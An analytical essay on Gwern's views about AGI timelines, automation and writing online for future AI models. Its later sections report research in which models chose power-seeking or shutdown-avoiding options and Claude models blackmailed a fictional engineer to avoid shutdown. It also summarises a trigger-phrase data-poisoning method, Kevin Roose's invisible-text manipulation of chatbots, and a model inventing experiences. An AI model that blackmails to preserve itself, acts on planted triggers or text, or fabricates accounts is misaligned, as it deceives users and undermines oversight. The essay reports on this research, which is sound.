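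Loss may be the wrong measure. People don't practise guessing the next token, and when Buck Shlegeris and colleagues tested them in 2022, they did worse than even a small version of GPT-3, which nobody would call an AGI. A model can therefore beat people on this measure and still lack most of their abilities. Reinforcement learning after pretraining also improves a model's reasoning without requiring it to get better at predicting web text. The models that produced the mathematical proofs of 2026 had, on these estimates, far less than 2.2 million times GPT-3's compute.

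### Whether to wait for the machine

Gwern's advice for the years before AGI is to be selective about projects. He tries to take on only work he would enjoy whatever AI can do, work that records something nobody has written down, or the human part of a larger job, such as writing a clear proposal that says what he wants and why it would be good, which a later AI can carry out. Many current projects, he says, will be useful for two or three years at best before an AI could have done the same thing. If AGI is late, little is lost, because "You can always go back and do it yourself if you're wrong!"

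In an invented example, a program would take someone 300 hours to write and then save 50 hours a year. Once capable AI exists, it can write the program with almost no human effort, so the only gain from writing it now is the 50 hours saved each year until then.

| AI able to do it arrives in | Hours saved before then | Hours of work | Net result of doing it now |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 years | 150 | 300 | 150 lost |
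| 6 years | 300 | 300 | Break even |
| 10 years | 500 | 300 | 200 gained |

The project should wait if AGI is three years away, but not if it is ten. Both estimates are reasonable, so the date matters more than the interview suggests.

Gwern would reply that one can wait three years and then look again. That helps, but waiting loses three years of use, or 150 hours, whether or not the AI arrives, and saves the 300 hours of work only if it does. Waiting is therefore better for this project only if AI is more than 50 percent likely to arrive within three years. A planning date without that probability isn't enough to decide whether to wait. For a program that saved only 10 hours a year, the threshold would be 10 percent, and Gwern's casual attitude would be right.

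The calculation also leaves out what people learn by doing things themselves, as Gwern did on Wikipedia. A young person who followed his filter strictly might put off that kind of learning, although Gwern could say that he enjoyed his.

Planning also depends on when AI can do the particular job, which can be well before AGI. For a lot of software, AI can already do it. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* describes AI agents in 2026 completing very large programming jobs when the result is easy to check. Someone who wrote a careful specification in 2024 and left the coding for later benefited from Gwern's advice.

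### Which jobs go first

Patel asked whether companies would automate from the top, starting with the chief executive, or from the bottom. Gwern thought all the pressures favored starting at the bottom. Replacing junior staff is easier to accept, and executives can keep moving up the hierarchy until a few people oversee a firm of AIs. He also expected AI to be short-sighted, making choices that each look justifiable but don't fit together over the years, so a firm with a human like Steve Jobs at the top, accepting and rejecting the AIs' proposals, should beat a firm with no people.

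The evidence on the first part is mixed. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen found in *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young...* (August 2026) that employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the American jobs most exposed to AI was 19 percent below that of their peers. This is what automation from the bottom would look like at an early stage. But Statistics Canada found no broad evidence that AI had substantially cut hiring, according to Head Topics' *StatCan study finds little evidence AI is driving youth hiring decline* (November 2026). Hiring of young Canadians had also fallen in jobs with little exposure to AI, so something else must explain at least part of the decline. Neither result is much evidence for or against the later stages, in which AI would replace managers.

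As for short-sightedness, the length of tasks that AI can handle has grown quickly. Redwood Research's *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025) forecast that this length would double about every 170 days. On that trend, by around the start of 2028 models would complete half of all software tasks that take a person two weeks. Redwood Research had expected slightly slower progress in 2026 than in 2025, but after seeing what agents did in 2026, it expected much faster progress.

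Most of these tasks have a clear test of success, though, while a company's strategy can't be judged until years later. *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan, November 2026) describes a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on tasks that can be verified and on open-ended ones. This is roughly Gwern's distinction between carrying out a plan and having the taste to choose one. Outsiders can find it hard to tell whether people or AI made the choices. In September 2026 Anthropic said that about 950 Claude agents had searched DNA databases for 21 hours and found a new enzyme system. Mario Rodríguez Mestre, who had worked with a Copenhagen team on what he called essentially the same finding, told CNN that people had probably guided the search more than Anthropic suggested.

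Another of Gwern's ideas fits poorly with his faith in human vision. Once AIs can be copied exactly, he says, a firm could copy whole departments, with a manager, a programmer and a lawyer who work well together, then vary the copies at random and keep whichever does best. But if owners can select departments by results, they can select entire firms the same way, including the chief executive, and that would reward the long-term judgment he expects AIs to lack. Human executives are protected mainly because a strategy can take ten years to succeed or fail, which makes each round of selection very slow.

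### An essay as good as Gwern's

Gwern expected choosing to be the last task he would still do himself. His "AI minions" would bring him essays, and he would say which he liked and how to develop a good one further. He thought an AI might write a Gwern-quality essay without being an AGI, because many of his unwritten essays were "already mostly done" in the huge body of text on his site and only needed to be extracted.

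His later experience partly supports this. Branwen added an example to the transcript of a November 2025 talk and interview, *2025 Inkhaven Writing Interview*, about a short essay he made from someone's comment on the novel *Dune*. It took about an hour with a model's help, and he says Claude Opus 4.6 can produce a decent essay on the subject from a prompt with two sentences of content. Having a good idea is increasingly the bottleneck, and he thinks no current model could have come up with those two sentences.

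Gwern's account of writing poems fits his prediction that choosing would be the last job left to people better than it fits his claim that the ideas have to come from people. For one poem, he wanted to parody a dialogue between God and a saint by the Polish poet Czesław Miłosz, but the models failed completely. When he gave up and asked for anything on the theme, a Chinese model, Kimi K2, wrote a weak poem with a striking image of burning coal as unravelling old sunshine to power the machine's chips. He built a three-part poem around that image. For another poem, about a plane circling over San Francisco, a model suggested borrowing the form of William Carlos Williams's "The Red Wheelbarrow", and he saw at once that this was what he needed. In both cases a model supplied an important idea and Gwern recognized it.

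Patel's two or three years end between August 2026 and August 2027. Judging by Gwern's own evidence, a model can already do much of the writing, but it doesn't yet decide what is worth writing an essay about.

### The date in December 2026

Current AGI forecasts differ by decades, largely because they predict different things. The Decoder's *Deepmind co-founder Shane Legg sees 50 percent chance of "minimal AGI"* reports that Legg still gives even odds for 2028, but only for minimal AGI, an agent that can do the thinking tasks most people typically do. He expects full AGI, which could also do things like develop new scientific theories, three to six years after that.

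*Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (June 2026), from the Forecasting Research Institute, uses a more demanding milestone: AI that outperforms 90th-percentile professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation. Assuming this happens this century, the median expert said 2050 and the median superforecaster (someone with a strong record in forecasting contests) said 2047. The experts' median is close to what Gwern expected in 2010. People inside the industry expect faster progress. In Anthropic's *The AI expectations gap* (October 2026), 91 percent of the staff who responded thought AI would be capable of a Nobel-level discovery by 2030, compared with 39 percent of American adults. One such discovery is a much lower bar than outperforming professionals in all those occupations, so the two surveys conflict less than the dates suggest.

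Recent track records favour people who expect AGI sooner. The writer Benjamin Todd scored 18 months of predictions in *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (October 2026). Superforecasters and the public had underestimated progress the most, AI experts had also underestimated it, and company leaders had been slightly too optimistic. Superforecasters had expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach a combined 90 billion dollars in annualized revenue by the end of 2026, and by Todd's count they reached 100 billion in July. Todd, who is more bullish than most, had predicted that models would score 32 percent on the FrontierMath benchmark by the end of the year, but they reached 94 percent by September.

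This is a good reason to distrust the 2047 date, but it doesn't show how far to move it. Revenue and mathematics scores can rise very fast while some occupations resist automation for years, and a milestone that requires *every* occupation depends on the slowest. The slight excess of optimism among company leaders is also a small reason to doubt Amodei's "year or two". For Legg's minimal AGI, 2028 now looks like a reasonable central guess, but it looks early for the institute's milestone.

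The person with the 300-hour program doesn't need to settle any of this, because a model can probably write it today. The choice is harder for projects that depend on judgment nobody can easily check, such as a history of a small town or a long study of one's own patients. If AI can do those by 2028, it makes sense to put them off unless the author enjoys the work or can add unrecorded information. If the superforecasters are right about 2047, waiting could mean going without them for twenty years.

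## Writing for future AI systems

Gwern takes one part of his planning advice, recording what nobody has written down, much further than the rest. Many people were taking their writing offline to keep it away from AI companies. In August 2024, the month he talked to Patel, Gwern posted a few paragraphs on the forum LessWrong, under the name gwern, telling them to publish more of it instead. He later republished the paragraphs as a separate page, *You Should Write More Online*. *The wisdom of Gwern, why should you write?* (2024) brought the post to readers of the economist Tyler Cowen's blog, Marginal Revolution, that same August. The American Scholar's *Baby Shoggoth Is Listening* says that, as far as its writer can tell, all serious discussion of writing for AI goes back to Gwern.

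Patel asked whether Branwen wanted to have a small influence on the Shoggoth, a nickname for large language models, or to make sure that his own values and persona survived inside it. Branwen said both. He described writing as a way to vote on the Shoggoth's future with "one of the few currencies it acknowledges: tokens it has to predict". If your values and tastes aren't online, he said, then to the AI they don't exist, and that is dangerously close to saying that they won't exist.

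The comparison of writing to voting covers three mechanisms. Text can shift the knowledge and values of models in general, text about a person can change how models treat that person, and a large body of writing can let a later system imitate its author. The evidence is much stronger for some of these mechanisms than for others.

### What is worth writing down

One of the three kinds of work Gwern still allows himself is recording something that hasn't been written down, which he says helps "the future AI versions of me". In the post, he adds that writers should ask whether a text is useful for a language model to learn, and whether they would still write it if they knew a model could do so in four years. The first question doesn't filter out much, since, as one LessWrong reader replied, search-engine spammers would all say yes.

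Branwen mainly wants to record preferences, evaluations and judgments. "The AI cannot eat ice cream for you," he says, meaning that only you can decide which flavor you like, and that a choice made for you by anything else would be worthless because it wouldn't be your preference.

That is right about who gets to decide, but it doesn't follow that the preference needs writing down. A system that has read your opinions of two hundred films can probably guess your opinion of the next one. Gwern more or less grants this later in the interview. He expects future historians to recover any stable trait, the kind that would survive amnesia, from whatever writing you leave. But they can't recover things you could ordinarily forget, such as how you felt on a certain day or what you thought of a particular film. So a lifelong love of pistachio ice cream needs little documentation, while nobody will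 know about one disappointing ice cream on a trip unless you mention it. Taken strictly, the argument favors diaries and letters over essays.

### Can text change a model's values?

*Alignment Pretraining* (Tice, Radmard et al., 2026) is the most direct test of the first mechanism. The researchers trained four models with 6.9 billion parameters on about 550 billion tokens each and varied only the text about AI. One model was trained on ordinary web text, and another on the same text with most discussion of AI removed. The other two were also trained on millions of machine-written documents, about 1 percent of the total, about AIs facing high-stakes decisions. The AIs behaved badly in one model's documents and well in the other's. The researchers then gave all four models dilemmas with two options, one of which would help an AI gain power, deceive people or avoid being shut down. The table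 shows how often each model chose that option, first on dilemmas that the added documents had covered and then on dilemmas they had not.

| Text about AI in the training data | Covered dilemmas | Other dilemmas |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 45% | 40% |
| Most AI text removed | 31% | 22% |
| Extra documents about misbehaving AI | 51% | 40% |
| Extra documents about well-behaved AI | 9% | 6% |

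A model that guesses between two options will choose badly half the time. The 45 and 51 percent are close to that rate, so the table is weak evidence that reading about evil machines makes a model evil. The result in the last row is much more impressive because it extends to dilemmas that no added document described.

The effect also lasted through some later training. Tice and colleagues trained all four models on the same example conversations and preference comparisons, without reinforcement learning. Afterwards, when prompted to be helpful, honest and harmless, the model trained on text about well-behaved AI chose badly 9 percent of the time, compared with 34 percent for the one trained on ordinary text. The model trained on text about misbehaving AI also did better than the ordinary one, which is hard to explain if models simply imitate whatever is in their training text.

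Anthropic has used the method on its own models. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) describe a test in which Claude models sometimes blackmailed a fictional engineer to avoid being shut down. They think the model treated the scenario as the start of a dramatic story and relied on expectations about AI that it had most likely learned from science fiction. Further training on documents about the character Anthropic wants Claude to have, mixed with stories about admirable AIs, cut the blackmail rate from 65 to 19 percent. The reduction lasted through reinforcement learning.

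A blogger who publishes 1,000 words every day for fifteen years produces roughly 7 million tokens. Tice and colleagues added 5.5 billion, about 750 times as much, but Kutasov and colleagues got a significant improvement from only 14 million tokens of fiction, twice the blogger's output. However, the blogger can't control when a model sees the work. Anthropic gave its model the stories all together after pretraining, while the blogger's work would be scattered through a corpus of 15 trillion tokens, making up about one token in two million.

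### Who has the last word

Even the effects of concentrated training on a set of documents may not last if later training conflicts with them. Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*, invented a world in which an AI assigns crews to trading voyages. They trained a model with about 110 billion parameters on 190 million tokens of documents about a charter that assigns the work by fixed rules, regardless of price. Then they fine-tuned it on 8,192 examples in which the charter's choice was also the most profitable. When the charter and profit later conflicted, the model followed the charter 90 percent of the time. The researchers repeated the fine-tuning with just 164 of the examples changed to favor profit over the charter, and the figure dropped to 13 percent.

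The model could still describe and endorse the charter in conversation. In a related experiment with reinforcement learning, a different model sometimes quoted the charter in its reasoning and then picked the profitable crew anyway. Similarly, a model could easily know an essayist's argument and summarize it well, but not act on it.

These results conflict with Anthropic's less than they seem to. Kutasov and colleagues used reinforcement learning that rewarded harmless behavior, which was also the aim of their documents. In another Anthropic experiment, 41 million tokens about a model's intended character improved its behavior at every amount of fine-tuning tested, from 1,250 examples to 80,000, but there too the fine-tuning and the documents had the same aim. OpenAI got weaker results in *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?*. Baines and colleagues report that the benefits tended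 to disappear when OpenAI trained its models to reason, and that there was no clear improvement on more realistic tasks. Documents seem to work well alongside later training but badly in place of it.

The companies control that later training. Anthropic published a new constitution for Claude in January 2026, and Axios' *How Anthropic teaches Claude to be "good"* (2026) describes it as formalizing how the company trains Claude to reason about values in new situations. Nolan's *Anthropic rewrites Claude's guiding principles* (2026) explains that it replaced something closer to a simple list of rules. Companies can also remove text before training starts. Tice and colleagues flagged over 9 percent of their pretraining data using little more than a list of blocked terms.

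In a way Anthropic has proved Gwern right, since it now shapes a model's character by having models write stories and essays for it to read, though Anthropic has far more influence than anyone else. Gwern's best reply is his suggestion that text published now will be in the "seed" from which later systems generate their own training data, so a small early influence could grow. Forethought's *Stickiness in AI Behavioral Design* makes the related argument that the behavior companies aim for in today's models will strongly influence later, more powerful ones. If that is correct, the people with lasting influence are mostly those who write the constitutions. Adam Scholl, an alignment researcher, told The American Scholar that if AIs come to rely more on their own reasoning, that would leave "an overall rather uninspiring amount of influence".

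Scott Alexander reaches a similar view through a different argument in *Writing For The AIs*, on Astral Codex Ten. He imagines writing a good argument for atheism. Companies will probably train their models to be neutral about religion whatever the corpus contains. If they don't, and the model averages everything it has read, his essay will be averaged in with millennia of writing on the subject. If a superintelligent model instead thinks the question through for itself, it won't need his help. The essay would matter only if an AI were open to a good argument but unable to come up with it, and Alexander asks what theory of AI motivation would give that result.

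One of his readers on Astral Codex Ten points to the period before superintelligence, when AI systems can still learn from people. That seems right, and this period may be the one that matters if early models help make later ones. But the point supports writing down a new argument more than it supports writing about atheism, because the corpus already contains the arguments about atheism many times.

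Alexander is more positive about spreading knowledge. When he asks GPT about something that interests him, it sometimes refers him to one of his own old posts, and he would be glad if it did the same for the next thousand people. But he doubts this will last, because he expects AIs to be able to review the evidence as well as he can in a few years. Another reader answers that the best explainers draw on experience they have never written down, and that choosing what matters in a body of evidence takes judgment. This answer suits a nurse describing what goes wrong on a ward at night much better than somebody summarizing published papers. Gwern pursues a modest version of the same goal by uploading his source code to the code-sharing site GitHub, with plenty of explanation and examples, so that future models will be better at helping him.

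### Why a name is different

The objection that one writer's influence is lost in the average assumes that many others are writing about the same thing. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, studied a case where no one else does, testing how many web pages an attacker would have to plant to corrupt a model. They trained models with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters and mixed in documents that broke into gibberish after a trigger phrase. A hundred documents had no effect, but with 250, every model produced gibberish after the phrase and otherwise wrote normally. The largest model took no more planted documents to corrupt than the smallest, although it was trained on more than twenty times as much clean text and the 250 documents made up only 0.00016 percent of its training text.

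Extra clean text didn't weaken the effect of the poisoned documents because none of it contained the trigger, so none of it contradicted them. An unusual name is a bit like a trigger. If 250 pages mention an obscure potter and no others do, a model can learn about the potter only from those pages. This is an extrapolation, since Souly and colleagues didn't test biographies or opinions, and writing gibberish is about as easy a behavior as a model can learn. In a smaller experiment, they also found that a trigger that switched the model from English to German slowly lost its effect as the model trained on more clean text. Still, by this reasoning, an ordinary person has a much better chance of affecting what a model associates with their name than what it says about atheism.

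Gwern's example is Kevin Roose, a New York Times journalist who in February 2023 wrote about an unsettling conversation with Sydney, the chatbot in Microsoft's Bing search engine. Chatbots later became hostile to him. When he asked Meta's Llama 3 how it felt about him, it answered "I hate Kevin Roose," as Bhargava recounts in *How To Get Hated by AI*. Roose suspects that AI systems had trained on coverage of the affair and learned to connect his name with Sydney's demise, and he concludes in a passage Longreads quotes that "they saw me as a threat".

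In the interview, Gwern says that all current models mistreat Roose because the episode "revealed" him to be a privacy-invading liar. This claim goes well beyond the evidence. A few hostile replies don't show how every model treats him, and a model asked how it feels about the man from the Sydney story may simply continue the story. Roose is also an unusual case because his article went viral and many other outlets covered it, so much more than his own writing connected him with Sydney.

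Roose's attempt to repair his reputation complicates the example further. AI experts advised him to put favorable information on websites that chatbots use as sources, and he also added invisible text for them to find. According to The Decoder's *New York Times writer exposes how AI models can be fooled*, this demonstrated how easy chatbots are to manipulate. A trick that works within weeks has almost certainly reached the chatbot through web search, when it looks Roose up to answer a question, and not through new pretraining. This influence is quick, but the next page the chatbot finds can undo it. In Roose's New York Times article *How Do You Change a Chatbot's Mind?* (2024), the researcher Mark Riedl describes a slower kind of influence, in which text that a model memorizes is "memorialized in the language model".

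Gwern thinks he has benefited from something similar. He writes that current models contain a "Gwern" mentor character, who tends to appear when a conversation turns to language models. Janus, a pseudonymous writer on the behavior of language models, traces the character to Gwern's early essays on GPT-3, which were unusual in asking sympathetically what it is like to be such a system. The observation is informal, but it is consistent with the poisoning result, since Gwern wrote a lot about a subject that very few others were writing about.

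### Recognizing and imitating an author

The third mechanism requires a model to pick up what is distinctive about a writer, and models can clearly do some of this. *Large Language Models Threaten Double-blind Review* (2026) reports a test of identifying who wrote anonymized scientific papers, in which the candidates were experts in closely related fields. Language models got 42 percent right and human researchers 11 percent. This ability is also a danger to pseudonymous writers, which *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs* (2026) examines. Gwern acknowledges the danger in the opening lines of his post, where he says that models can already identify his own anonymous comments.

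Recognizing a writer is easier than imitating one, though, because a few habits can be enough to identify an author, while a good imitation has to get everything else right too. Gwern describes one failure in his LessWrong thread. He had proposed that the forum use a model to simulate comments from its regular users, to give authors feedback on drafts. Oliver Habryka, who helps run the site, showed him trial output from a model prompted to write comments that readers would rate highly. Highly rated comments often contain evidence from personal experience, so the model made some up. In Gwern's own example, a simulated Gwern might reply to a new idea with "I've tried X over 100 times and it never worked!"

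This fits his distinction between traits and memories. The model has learned that Gwern is the sort of person who runs experiments, but it has no record of the ones he didn't write up, so it invents experiments. People who hope to leave a usable likeness therefore have a good reason to publish their boring records too. Gwern also has a method that doesn't depend on training, which is to give the model instructions directly. His site's *Manual of Style* sets out his conventions for essays and code in a form that both people and language models can use, so a user can give it to any model along with a draft.

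Alexander accepts that a future AI could imitate him, but says the idea gives him the creeps. When he asks an AI to write in his style, the result has all the quirks he most dislikes. A better system might drop the quirks, but then he doesn't see why it should use his style at all.

### Whether the copy would be you

Gwern tells Patel that writing creates "a sort of immortality", and that you can shape your future self by writing as the person you would like to become. Alexander objects that many people share a style and a set of opinions while remaining different individuals, so even a superintelligence might not have enough information to recreate a particular person. By Gwern's own account, unrecorded memories are lost for good. Two sisters who agreed about everything and wrote alike could leave nearly identical essays after very different lives, and a reconstruction based on the essays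 could not be identified as one sister or the other.

The American Scholar compares the hope to Pascal's wager, the argument that a believer loses little if God doesn't exist and gains everything if God does. Writing yourself down takes some time, and you or something close to you might live almost forever. The wager works only if a copy's life would be good. Alexander hints that it might not be by mentioning Miguel Acevedo, a short-story character whose brain scan other people copy and put to work.

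Gwern seems to know that the immortality is partial. He ends his post, without comment, with a passage from Jorge Luis Borges about the difference between the man and the public author called "Borges". The man expects to die for good, with only "some instant" of himself surviving in the author.

Alexander is most tempted by the idea that an AI able to model him might move towards his values, but he distrusts this idea too. He argues that an AI that consults people fairly must already share his basic values, such as freedom and fairness, and he doesn't think he should impose his other values on his descendants. If a future AI did hold an election among everyone who has ever lived, he says, each person's ballot would need only a short list of moral opinions, not a whole career of writing.

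He is probably right about moral questions. The list would be no use for the details Gwern wants to save, like the cone in Lisbon, but those matter mostly to people who care about the person concerned. Alexander would mind a little if people forgot him. He thinks it is enough for his writing to stay available, because people still seek out past writers such as Shakespeare. That is easier for him to say because he has many readers. Hardly anyone will look for the potter's diary, so an AI that reads everything may be its only reader.
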